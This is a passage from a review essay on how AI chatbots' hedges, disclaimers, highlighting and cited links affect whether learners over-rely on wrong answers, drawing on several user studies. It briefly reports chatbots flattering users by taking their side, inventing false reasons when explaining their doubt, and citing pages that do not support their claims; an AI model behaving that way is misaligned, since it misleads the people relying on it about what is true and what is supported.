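| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 56.4% | 7.8% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 52.0% | 16.9% |

Even without AI, people gave the same wrong answer as the AI 35.3% of the time. So hedges removed some of the over-reliance the AI caused, but much of it remained.

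Impersonal hedges seem to have made people more cautious only about the answers that carried them. People in that group accepted wrong answers without a hedge about as often (67.2%) as people who saw no hedges. In the first-person group, people were also more cautious about wrong answers without a hedge, accepting 56.4% of them. First-person hedges may therefore have lowered reliance on the AI as a whole, which is what designers hope a blanket disclaimer will do. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the figures come from separate statistical models, so small differences between them mean little.

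Participants' explanations fit this account. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought that the question was hard or that the sources conflicted. To a beginner learning about confidence intervals, "It's not clear what the 95% means" would wrongly suggest that statisticians disagree about the definition, when only the chatbot is unsure of it.

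Kim's results are stronger evidence that first-person hedges help than that they work better than impersonal ones, because the two groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Hedges also prompted some people to look elsewhere. The first-person group reported doing their own internet searches for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. This is encouraging for novices, who usually can't correct an answer without another source.

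### The same level of doubt throughout

An explanation that hedges every sentence sounds moderately unsure throughout. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) tested the effect of tone with 156 people playing Codenames, a game in which players use one-word clues to work out which words on a grid belong to their team. A language model helped them while expressing low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance, whether the model's accuracy was high or low.

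The Codenames result probably doesn't carry over to explanations. A clue in the game can plausibly fit several words, so a partner who says "it could be" is describing the clue correctly and inviting the player to think. The meaning of a confidence interval, by contrast, is settled. A beginner also has little to contribute to the decision, whereas anyone who speaks the language can judge whether two words are related.

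If a moderate tone raises trust regardless of accuracy, it could also increase over-reliance on a poor model. The paper recommends balanced expressions of uncertainty but puts accuracy first, especially when the task is difficult or the AI is weak.

### A disclaimer, highlighting and an unstated answer compared

Bo and colleagues, whose results with jars of chickpeas and jellybeans appeared earlier, compared three ways of changing the same advice from GPT-4o. The first added a disclaimer, a fixed sentence at the end asking readers to verify the advice because the model might not know their full situation. The second highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability, in red below about 37% and in pink from there to about 61%. The third made the answer implicit by giving the reasoning without stating the conclusion.

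Participants answered two LSAT logic questions and estimated the contents of two jars, both before and after seeing the advice. The next table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, people count as relying on the advice only if they adopted it almost completely, a stricter rule than the one used for the earlier figures.

| Advice | LSAT: over-reliance | LSAT: under-reliance | Jars: over-reliance | Jars: under-reliance |
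|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% | 32% | 53% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 21% | 61% |
| With highlighting | 38% | 48% | 23% | 70% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 33% | 66% |

On the LSAT questions, people over-relied less with each of the three changes, but they also under-relied more with every change except the disclaimer. People with the disclaimer followed good advice 1.62 times as often as bad advice, compared with 1.17 times for people given ordinary advice. This was the only significant improvement in appropriate reliance in the experiment. On the jars, people with the disclaimer followed both good and bad advice less.

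The good result for the disclaimer is less convincing than it looks. Bo and colleagues compared each of the three changes with ordinary advice on three measures, once for the LSAT and three times for the jars, using a different threshold each time. That makes 36 comparisons, of which about two would be significant by chance alone, and the disclaimer's result had a p-value of 0.04. Each person also saw only four pieces of advice, so the disclaimer was still new to them.

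The LSAT questions also suited a request to verify, because participants could test each argument from the text of the question, even though they could not use outside sources. A novice with no textbook open can't check sentence 3 that way.

Highlighting was also the only change that made people rate the advice as significantly less accurate, less helpful and less useful for their confidence. On the LSAT questions, people who saw highlighting gained more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. Participants knew that the colours meant "uncertain" and "slightly uncertain", but nobody told them they came from word probabilities. Word probabilities also reflect doubt about phrasing, so many of the coloured words probably gave readers nothing to check.

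### Fixed warnings in other settings

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by its particular false statements. However, Bo and colleagues cite a classroom test in which a similar disclaimer reduced students' over-reliance on wrong guidance.

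A warning can lower trust without changing what people conclude. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some participants saw a banner above the chat throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

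People who saw the banner rated the chatbot as somewhat less trustworthy and less objective (Cohen's $d$ between 0.11 and 0.18). But they were about as convinced as those who didn't see it that they had been in the right ($d=0.08$, which could easily be chance), and no more willing to repair the relationship. A milder banner, which stated only that the chatbot was not human, had no detectable effect.

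This result about flattery may not apply to factual explanations, because people may want to believe that they behaved well, but few beginners care which definition of a confidence interval is true. Ibrahim and colleagues recognise this and ask whether warnings about mistakes have the same limits. The result is still a reason to doubt studies that measure only trust, because a disclaimer could lower a learner's rating of a chatbot without changing the learner's false belief.

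More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues report that describing where an AI tends to fail helped people catch errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. A statistics tutor could include a standing note that chatbots often misstate what the 95% in a confidence interval means.

Such a note could warn of errors that a hedge based on the model's own confidence would miss. A model that repeats the misconception in every sample will look certain, so no hedge will appear, but teachers who know the misconception can still write the warning. However, someone has to know in advance where the errors are, which is feasible for an introductory statistics course and much harder for a chatbot that answers questions on everything.

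### Highlighting doubtful passages

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, the experiment on levels of detail from the previous section, used eight hard medical questions, as Kim's experiment did. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, and half of them were wrong. The 192 participants saw the same text with no marks, a single uncertainty score for the answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words. They could open links and search the web.

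| Marks | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 17% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 55% | 23% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 52% | 18% | 64.6% |
| Shading on words | 57% | 11% | 64.8% |

None of the marks made people's final answers more accurate. Shading on words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the increase was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. This may have happened because readers took unshaded text as safe. Some participants said the shading showed them where to look, but opinions were more divided on it than on the other marks.

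The result is partly due to the marks themselves. The researchers used common methods of estimating uncertainty and did not select cases where the estimates were good, because they wanted to reproduce what current systems would show. Language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so the marks probably often failed to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The experiment is a fair test of the highlighting a developer could easily have added at the time, but it can't show how people would respond to marks that usually fell on errors.

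People relied on the AI less with word shading in Bo's LSAT task, but more in this one. The two experiments differed in several ways, including whether people answered before they saw the AI's text and whether they could search the web. The shading didn't clearly help people tell when the AI was right and when it was wrong in either experiment. Bo and colleagues cite an earlier product-search experiment in which highlighting did reduce over-reliance among people choosing a car. A doubtful fact about a car is easy to understand and look up, while a shaded word in a medical argument is harder to interpret.

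Better highlighting would need a program that finds wrong passages and marks their boundaries correctly. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested an automatic detector on 10,066 passages that human annotators had labelled as false or unsupported. The detector marked at least part of 74.9% of them. The annotators had mislabelled 64% of the passages it missed entirely. If the remaining labels were all correct, the detector marked at least part of about 89% of the real errors.

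The boundaries were less accurate. When the detector marked too much, it included 23 extra words on average, and when it marked too little, it left out 31. Sentence 3 in the confidence-interval example has 19 words, so an error of that size could highlight a correct sentence as well. The detector could also compare each passage with a reference text. A chatbot that explains a subject from memory has no such text, so its errors are harder to find.

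Colour can also mark support instead of doubt. *HoT* (2025) describes answers that highlight the facts they take from the question, so that a reader can match the reasoning to its source. People judged these answers in nearly 25% less time than the same answers without highlights. With the highlights, they correctly judged 84% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, which means they still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. The method also depends on a question that supplies the facts, so it would not help a beginner who only asks what a confidence interval is.

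### Saying what is in doubt and how to check it

Learners can't tell from highlighting alone what might be wrong with a sentence. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 people to mark anything doubtful in long AI-written texts and explain their thinking as they read. Exact dates, names and numbers often made them suspicious, as did vague wording. When they lacked background knowledge, they tended to doubt the whole text and could not point to particular statements. They wanted to know why a passage was doubtful, and some needed background before they could judge it.

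The researchers then built U-Lens, an interface that highlights doubtful words, sentences and connections between statements, and lists them from most to least doubtful. Selecting one opens a card that explains what may be wrong and suggests a next step, such as a web search or a follow-up question.

Eighteen regular chatbot users, aged 18 to 26, tested U-Lens on texts about a person, a historical event or a scientific idea. Most knew little about their topics. Each person checked one text with U-Lens and another with a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. Both displays used the same method to estimate errors in sentences. Participants could make only five checks per text, as if preparing material for a classmate under time pressure.

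| Result | Labels on sentences | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on passages without an error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Mental demand, on a seven-point scale | 5.56 | 3.94 |
| Right judgments about the checked passages | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, and the last was not. U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check. The evidence that it helped them reach the right verdict is much weaker, partly because the study was small.

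Comparing the first and last rows suggests why. With U-Lens, about 97% of the checked passages contained an error, so calling every one of them wrong would have been right almost every time. Participants were right 72.5% of the time, although they could open a Wikipedia page and question two AI models. Some may have recorded a real error as impossible to verify. Finding a doubtful passage is therefore not enough to ensure that people judge it correctly, even when they have an explanation of the doubt and a source to check.

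Still, all but one participant said the cards helped them see what was at issue, and ten said the system helped them decide what to ask or look for. Participants followed the main recommended action in about half of their checks, so they did not simply leave the decision to the system. Eight complained that the cards were repetitive or contained too much information. Two or three sentences might be enough for a beginner, as in the last row of the opening table.

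Marking some passages can also make people neglect the rest. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Six raised concerns about reading in fragments or understanding the whole text less well. The study did not report how many errors people missed, so we can't tell from it how often this happened. In Kim's experiment, hedging some answers did not make people more likely to accept wrong answers that had no hedge, which suggests that the problem is not inevitable.

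The texts also came from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the researchers left out those that were nearly free of errors. A stronger chatbot would make far fewer errors, so a larger share of the interface's warnings would be false alarms. U-Lens also differs from the plain labels in its ranking, its more precise marks and its explanations, and the experiment can't show which of these produced the benefit.

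To name the exact doubt in a hedge, a chatbot needs to have the correct interpretation available. It could write that the 95% might describe the method instead of the interval if its repeated answers conflict, but not if every answer contains the same misconception. Steyvers and colleagues also found that a model sometimes invented false reasons when told to explain its doubt. A more modest hedge would be "I may have the meaning of the 95% wrong, so compare it with the definition in a textbook". The learner then knows what to look up, and the hedge adds no new claim about statistics.

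### What too much hedging costs

The drawback people mention most often is habituation, where users stop noticing a warning after seeing it many times. This is plausible, since most people ignore notices that never change, but there is little direct evidence that it happens with AI disclaimers. Bo and colleagues expect the effect of a fixed disclaimer to fade and suggest that it may work best for new users or in short sessions, but they did not test this.

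In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) offers evidence of what he calls banner blindness, from 52 people who rated short pieces of advice with and without disclaimers. Asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them, people gave an average of 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer and 3.40 when there was a bold one. The differences between placements were not significant. Since people gave similar ratings even when there was no disclaimer, their answers are a poor measure of whether they noticed one.

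The survey also took under ten minutes and did not track how responses changed with repetition. To show habituation, researchers would have to give the same learners the same warning for days or weeks and measure whether they check less. The same test would be worth running on targeted signals, because a learner who looks up ten flagged sentences and finds nothing wrong has good reason to ignore the next flag.

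People can also misread the motive behind a hedge. One of Todkar's respondents felt more confident in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. A few of Kim's participants thought the AI hedged to avoid liability, to protect its credibility or to seem more human. Most of those who saw hedges took them roughly as intended, so misreading seems a smaller problem than habituation could be.

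Hedging can also make people less willing to use a system. In Kim's experiment, people who saw first-person hedges on half the answers rated their intention to use the AI at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the group without hedges. One person who saw the hedges said the AI was so non-committal that they couldn't trust it. The lower rating was reasonable, because the AI was wrong half the time. But a beginner who reacted the same way to a chatbot that is nearly always right would lose a good way to learn.

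The best evidence concerns the loss of trust in right answers. Kim's results allow a rough estimate of when hedging does more harm than good. Let $r$ be the share of the AI's answers that are right, $g$ the gain in people's accuracy when a wrong answer carries a hedge, and $l$ the loss when a right answer carries one. Hedges placed at random improve accuracy only if

$$(1-r)\,g>r\,l,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r<\frac{g}{g+l}.$$

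First-person hedges had a gain $g$ of 8.4 percentage points and a loss $l$ of 3.0, so adding them at random helps only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. Impersonal hedges had a gain of 15.2 points and a loss of 11.7, which lowers that limit to about 57%. The AI in Kim's study was right 50% of the time, below both limits. Current chatbots' accuracy is well above both on most introductory material.

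Applied to the earlier example of 100 statements, 10 of them wrong, the first-person figures imply that hedging every statement would lead people to reject about one more wrong statement and about three more right ones. Hedging only the 8 wrong and 9 right statements that the earlier signal flagged would lead them to reject about 0.7 more wrong statements and about 0.3 more right ones.

These figures assume that people would react to a mostly accurate chatbot as Kim's participants did to one that was wrong half the time. They might well take its hedges less seriously, or more seriously because it hedges less often. If they do react the same way, well-placed hedges gain less than half a correct judgment per 100 statements. Checking all 17 flagged statements in a dependable source would gain eight correct judgments.

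## Whether citing sources leads people to check

The estimate that checking 17 flagged statements would gain eight correct judgments assumes that a beginner opens a dependable source and understands it. Many chatbots now put links beside their answers, which should make checking easier. But links also make an answer look well researched, and a reader who takes them as proof has less reason to open them.

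### From a link to a corrected belief

Suppose a chatbot puts a link to a statistics textbook after sentence 3, the false claim that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 168 cm and 172 cm. For the link to correct a beginner, the page has to exist and has to show that the claim is wrong. The beginner then has to open it, understand it and give up the false belief. If each probability is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier ones have,

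$$P(\text{corrected})=p_{\text{exists}}\;p_{\text{relevant}}\;p_{\text{opened}}\;p_{\text{understood}}\;p_{\text{accepted}}.$$

As a made-up example, if 98% of links work, 25% of beginners open the page, and the other three steps succeed 60%, 50% and 80% of the time, the link corrects about 6% of beginners. Repairing every broken link would hardly change this, but getting every beginner to open the page would raise it to about 24%.

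When a chatbot makes a true statement, the page it cites has to support it. But a page that supports a false statement does harm, because readers who check it become more confident in the error.

Novices are most likely to fail by not opening the cited page or not understanding it. They seldom have a reason to suspect a particular sentence, and the statistics learners described earlier missed most errors even though they had a textbook and a search engine. A correct page can also mislead them. Many textbooks use the phrase "we are 95% confident that the interval contains the true mean". A statistician reads this as a statement about the method, but to a beginner it looks like confirmation of sentence 3.

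### How often the source supports the claim

Chatbots now seldom invent sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that only 1% to 2% of the cited web addresses were invented. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested models that search the web and write long reports. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject.

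A cited page on the right subject often doesn't contain the claim. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined its AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. In response to one parent's question about whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) and *DeepTRACE* (2025) report similar failures in biomedical research and AI search.

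| What researchers measured | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cited claims that the page supports (Onweller and colleagues) | 11 proprietary models writing research reports | 39–77% |
| Cited statements that a cited page supports (Agnoli and colleagues) | Google's AI Overviews on health | about 57% |
| Citations whose paper supports the claim (*OpenBioRQ*) | Three open-weight models | 37% fully, 47% partly |
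| Citation accuracy (*DeepTRACE*) | Three AI search engines | 40–68% |
| Claims that the citation right after them supports (Amani and colleagues) | Four chatbots | 30–46% |

The figures are not directly comparable. Amani's percentages are shares of all claims, including claims supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer. Onweller's team counted a claim as unsupported whenever the page left it uncertain, and applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Some failures may therefore be sentences that the citation was not intended to support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another test with much better results, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. Even so, a beginner can't assume that a link beside a sentence leads to evidence for it.

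When Onweller's team raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader would have seen no warning of the decline. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

In the health overviews, 21% of all statements were factual claims without a citation. Overviews with no sources at all were more common for questions that the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

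A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the sources supported the statements. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) likewise found no significant link between how often six chatbots cited sources and how often they were right, though with only six chatbots it could have detected only a very strong link. But Amani's team, which rated individual claims instead of whole answers, found that ChatGPT's supported claims were more factual than its unsupported ones (3.47 against 2.84 out of 5). A beginner who can't find a claim on the cited page should treat it as unchecked, not false, and look elsewhere.

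### How often people open sources

In everyday use, people almost never open the sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. When a page had an AI Overview, people clicked a source cited in it on about 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no overview, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. The researchers counted at most three cited links per overview, so the true rate for cited sources may be slightly higher. Many people also had no particular need to check what they had looked up.

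Asking people to judge an answer's accuracy doesn't make them check its sources routinely. In Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), 12 undergraduates assessed the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking about 12% of the time. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for a chatbot with less accurate references. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but they hovered more than they clicked, which suggests that people would look at a preview more readily than open a page.

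### How links affect trust

Links can make people trust an answer more even if they never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations were either relevant pages from a Google search or random ones from other participants' questions. Each appeared as a number that showed its web address only when the participant hovered over it. The researchers counted hovering as a check, whether or not the participant read the page.

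Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers. Checking was associated with lower trust, as Ding and colleagues had predicted on the theory that people monitor what they distrust. But seeing that a citation's address was unsuitable could also lower trust.

Answers with random citations that people checked averaged 7.55, not significantly different from answers with no citations. The paper gives no separate average for answers whose random citations went unchecked. Its regression, which adjusts for age, education and other characteristics, puts answers with random citations, checked or not, 0.13 points above answers with none. People checked only a minority of the random citations and rated those answers lower, so the unchecked answers probably scored slightly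 more than 0.13 points above answers with none.

According to the abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but chance could easily produce a gap of 0.13. Trust was also 0.27 points higher with relevant citations than with random ones, which is odd because people who didn't hover could not tell the two apart. Part of that difference probably comes from who happened to be in each group.

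Li and Aral (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed 4,927 US adults AI answers on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Reference links raised trust, and broken, invalid or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people with less education. Like novices, they have fewer ways to judge an answer by its content, though having less education is not the same as being new to a subject.

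The links led people to click more and spend more time on the results. When highlighting showed the model's confidence, people trusted the answers less, clicked less and spent less time evaluating them. They may have discounted the answers instead of investigating them.

### Explanations and sources compared

Higher trust doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured decisions in a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The same researcher led this experiment and the earlier one on hedged medical answers. Participants answered eight trivia questions that each had two possible answers. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the people answered each question correctly.

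Participants saw eight answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta, four of which were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. Every participant saw each format once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Participants could open them but were asked not to do their own searches.

| What came with the answer | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
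|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. With sources alone, people accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones than when they had an explanation too. If $r$ is the share of a chatbot's answers that are right, giving both produces more correct decisions than sources alone when

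$$6.5\,r>8.7\,(1-r),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r>57\%.$$

Current chatbots are well above this on introductory material, and a learner needs the explanation anyway.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 did so every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't open the links and 19.5% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so the pages may not have caused the whole difference. Those who opened a source still answered incorrectly most of the time, so getting people to open a page is not enough, even when the page is good.

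When people opened a source, they also spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes against 1.1). A beginner reading a lesson of 30 statements is unlikely to spend an extra minute on each, so checking has to be selective.

In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions. They clicked on sources far more often than the online participants (63.8% against 25.8%), perhaps because a researcher was watching. One question involved doubling grains of rice across the squares of a Go board. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a participant who knew little about language models accepted its answer until they saw the correct size in a source. This error was easy to check because anyone could look up the board size, but a misconception about confidence intervals would be much harder to catch by reading a source.

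### Contradictions that a beginner can see

Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

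A reader can notice the first contradiction without knowing anything about South America, because the text contains two statements that can't both be true. This gives a novice the reason for suspicion that an expert would get from prior knowledge. The novice then knows which statements to check, though not always which one is wrong.

The evidence for this effect is limited. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of the 12 wrong explanations rather than assigning them at random, so something else about those three questions may have made people doubt the answers. Even with the contradiction, most people accepted the wrong answer.

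Beginners can use a contradiction only if they recognise it. Suppose an explanation of confidence intervals says that larger samples give narrower intervals, then gives a width of 4 cm for 100 people and 8 cm for 400. A careful beginner could notice the conflict. But if the explanation contains sentence 3 and later says that the true mean is fixed and only the interval varies, the beginner will probably see no conflict. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions, which could help in such cases. Consistent explanations can still be wrong, and in this experiment they misled people most.

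### Making a check cheap enough to do

Designers can make checking easier by showing learners the evidence directly. Different ways of doing this help with different steps of checking, and most of the research on them involved people who were not studying a subject.

| What the learner gets | Step it makes easier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A link | Finding a source | Not from learners: most of Kim's trivia participants never opened one |
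| A quoted passage beside the claim | Opening the source and finding the right place | Not from learners: interviews about mock-ups, and students' preference for hovering |
| A textbook section | Understanding the source | From learners, but with a whole textbook: most errors went unreported |
| A calculation to redo or code to run | Seeing the error without relying on an authority | From learners: some programming students saw that code failed but not why |

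Warren and colleagues showed their eight interviewees mock-ups of pop-up panels with excerpts from the cited page, but these interviews can't establish whether learners would check more. With a quotation, learners don't have to open the page and search through it. The quotation should be an exact copy, since a model can make mistakes when it writes it itself. Onweller and colleagues note that Anthropic already offers developers a feature that links a claim to the exact characters in the source document.

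A quotation does little to help readers understand, and it could make some errors more convincing. If a chatbot printed the textbook phrase about being "95% confident" beside sentence 3, many beginners would assume the sentence was correct. A short textbook section that explains the usual misreading would be more useful. The results from learners who had a whole textbook don't show how well a link from a doubtful sentence to the right section would work.

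A small calculation can show what is wrong with sentence 3. This one makes the same point as the earlier example of two instrument readings, but a beginner can do it by hand. Suppose a faulty counter shows a hidden whole number either one too high or one too low, equally often, and you take two readings. If they differ, you name the number between them. If they match, you name the number just below. The learner can list the four equally likely cases:

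- both readings high: the rule is right
- first high, second low: right
- first low, second high: right
- both low: wrong

The rule is right 75% of the time. But if the readings are 6 and 8, the hidden number is certainly 7. The 75%, like the 95% in a confidence interval, describes the method and not this particular answer.

A learner could work through this exercise in a few minutes without a textbook. But the chatbot has to set it up correctly, and a model that repeats the misconception might not. The exercise also works only for claims that a calculation can test, such as the tax due on a given income. For a historical date or the function of a type of immune cell, the learner still needs a source.

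## What expressed uncertainty does to learning

Doubt in a chatbot's wording could give a learner a reason to open a source or work through an exercise. But the learner may instead ignore the chatbot and study nothing in its place, and so accept fewer wrong statements without knowing any more about the subject. Most experiments on signals of doubt measure what people accept while the AI's answer is on screen, and few measure what they learn.

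### A chatbot that always sounds unsure

In their 2026 study, Li and colleagues tested two changes to a chatbot that teaches a STEM subject. One version always expressed uncertainty, and another gave shorter answers. Like the team's 2025 study, this one was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always sounded unsure. This fits Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, in which first-person hedges reduced over-reliance. But the effects on learning were mixed. Li's team concludes that designers need to make the expressions of uncertainty more credible and keep people engaged in learning even when they stop using the chatbot.

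Constant doubt doesn't help learners tell a chatbot's wrong answers from its right ones, so they can only ignore the doubt or ignore the chatbot. Whether ignoring the chatbot helps them depends on how often it is wrong and how well they would do without it. Let $r$ be the share of topics that the chatbot explains correctly, $t$ a learner's average score after a correct explanation and $w$ the score after a wrong one. A learner who believes everything then scores

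$$r\,t+(1-r)\,w$$

on average, and gains by giving up the chatbot only if they would score higher alone.

The practice scores that Stevens News reported for the 2025 study give rough values of 63% for $t$ and 27% for $w$. The average is then 45% if the chatbot is wrong on half the topics, and about 59% if it is wrong on one topic in ten. Someone who would score 50% with only a textbook should therefore give up the first chatbot and keep the second. These scores come from people who had the chatbot open, so they only illustrate the point. But a chatbot that always sounds unsure would sound the same in both cases, which could be one reason the effects on learning were mixed.

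The shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to use other resources more. This makes sense if learners caught the errors visible in the text itself. Suppose a chatbot writes that larger samples give narrower intervals, that sample B is larger than sample A, and that B's interval must therefore be wider. A beginner who can notice the faulty conclusion when the three statements are next to each other may miss it when several paragraphs separate them.

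Shorter answers would probably do little to help a beginner spot the error in sentence 3, which falsely claims that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 168 cm and 172 cm. The sentence contains no faulty step, and recognizing the error requires some knowledge of sampling. Shortening an explanation can also make it harder to understand. Without the example about the heights of adults in a town, the five sentences about confidence intervals would be shorter but harder to picture.

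### A warning about a tutor that made no mistakes

*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested a blanket disclaimer in ordinary lessons at a secondary school in Tokyo. The 252 pupils, aged 12 and 13, practised solving pairs of linear equations for about half an hour over two lessons. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave them hints and feedback.

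A pop-up message appeared each of the three times the program introduced a new method of solving the equations. Some pupils read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others read only that they should pay careful attention to his messages. Both groups had the same tutor, and he made no mistakes. The researchers had programmed every hint in advance without using a language model.

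The warned pupils asked for 1.09 hints per step on average, compared with 0.75 in the other group. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation and statistically significant (p = 0.02). They made slightly more errors per step (0.49 against 0.46) and took about 18% longer, but neither of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers had planned to compare test scores from before and after the practice. Class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the second test, so the paper reports no results on learning.

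Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made pupils more reflective. A pupil who doubted a hint could have asked for another to clarify it. Or the warning may have made pupils more aware of their own uncertainty, because they could no longer treat Maddox as an authority. In either case, the extra hints would reflect more careful work.

The researchers acknowledge that pupils may instead have been abusing the help. Tutoring programs often make each successive hint more explicit, so a pupil can click through them until the program gives the answer to the step. A pupil who has lost confidence in the tutor may have less patience for working through its advice.

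The error rates don't show whether pupils thought harder about the hints or used them to get the answers. Either should have led to fewer errors, but no such reduction appeared. It would help to know how long pupils spent on each hint, whether they tried the step before asking, and whether they could later solve a similar step without help. Even if pupils did think harder, asking Maddox to clarify its own hints is not an independent check. Pupils may have compared a hint with their own working, but the program's logs would not have recorded it.

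Besides mentioning mistakes, the warning told pupils to think critically, which the other message did not, and that instruction might have had some effect on its own. The number of hints varied widely between pupils, so a few heavy users could account for much of the gap. On the other hand, pupils from both groups sat in the same classrooms, and any who talked about the pop-ups would have made the groups more alike.

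Maddox could not make the mistakes that the pop-up warned of, so the experiment shows that a warning can change how pupils work even when there are no such mistakes to find. If such a warning turned out to improve learning, a designer would have a reason to add it even to a tutor that cannot make those mistakes.

### Whether understated confidence teaches better

The same temptation arises with numeric confidence. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, novices who judged pictures of white blood cells became better calibrated only if they had seen probabilities that understated the classifier's accuracy. Being honest about the model therefore seems to conflict with helping the learner.

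The classifier's probabilities understated its accuracy because its developers had trained it to predict the average probability that skilled human annotators would give for each cell. It therefore learned a human level of certainty, even though it was right about 94% of the time. After the researchers corrected the probabilities, more than 80% of them were at most 10% or at least 90%, and the classifier's calibration error fell from 0.036 to 0.005.

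The novices were right only about 70% of the time at the start, yet nearly half of their own judgments were just as extreme. The researchers described this overconfidence with an equation that links the probability $x$ a person states to the share $P$ of such cells that are really blasts:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}+\beta.$$

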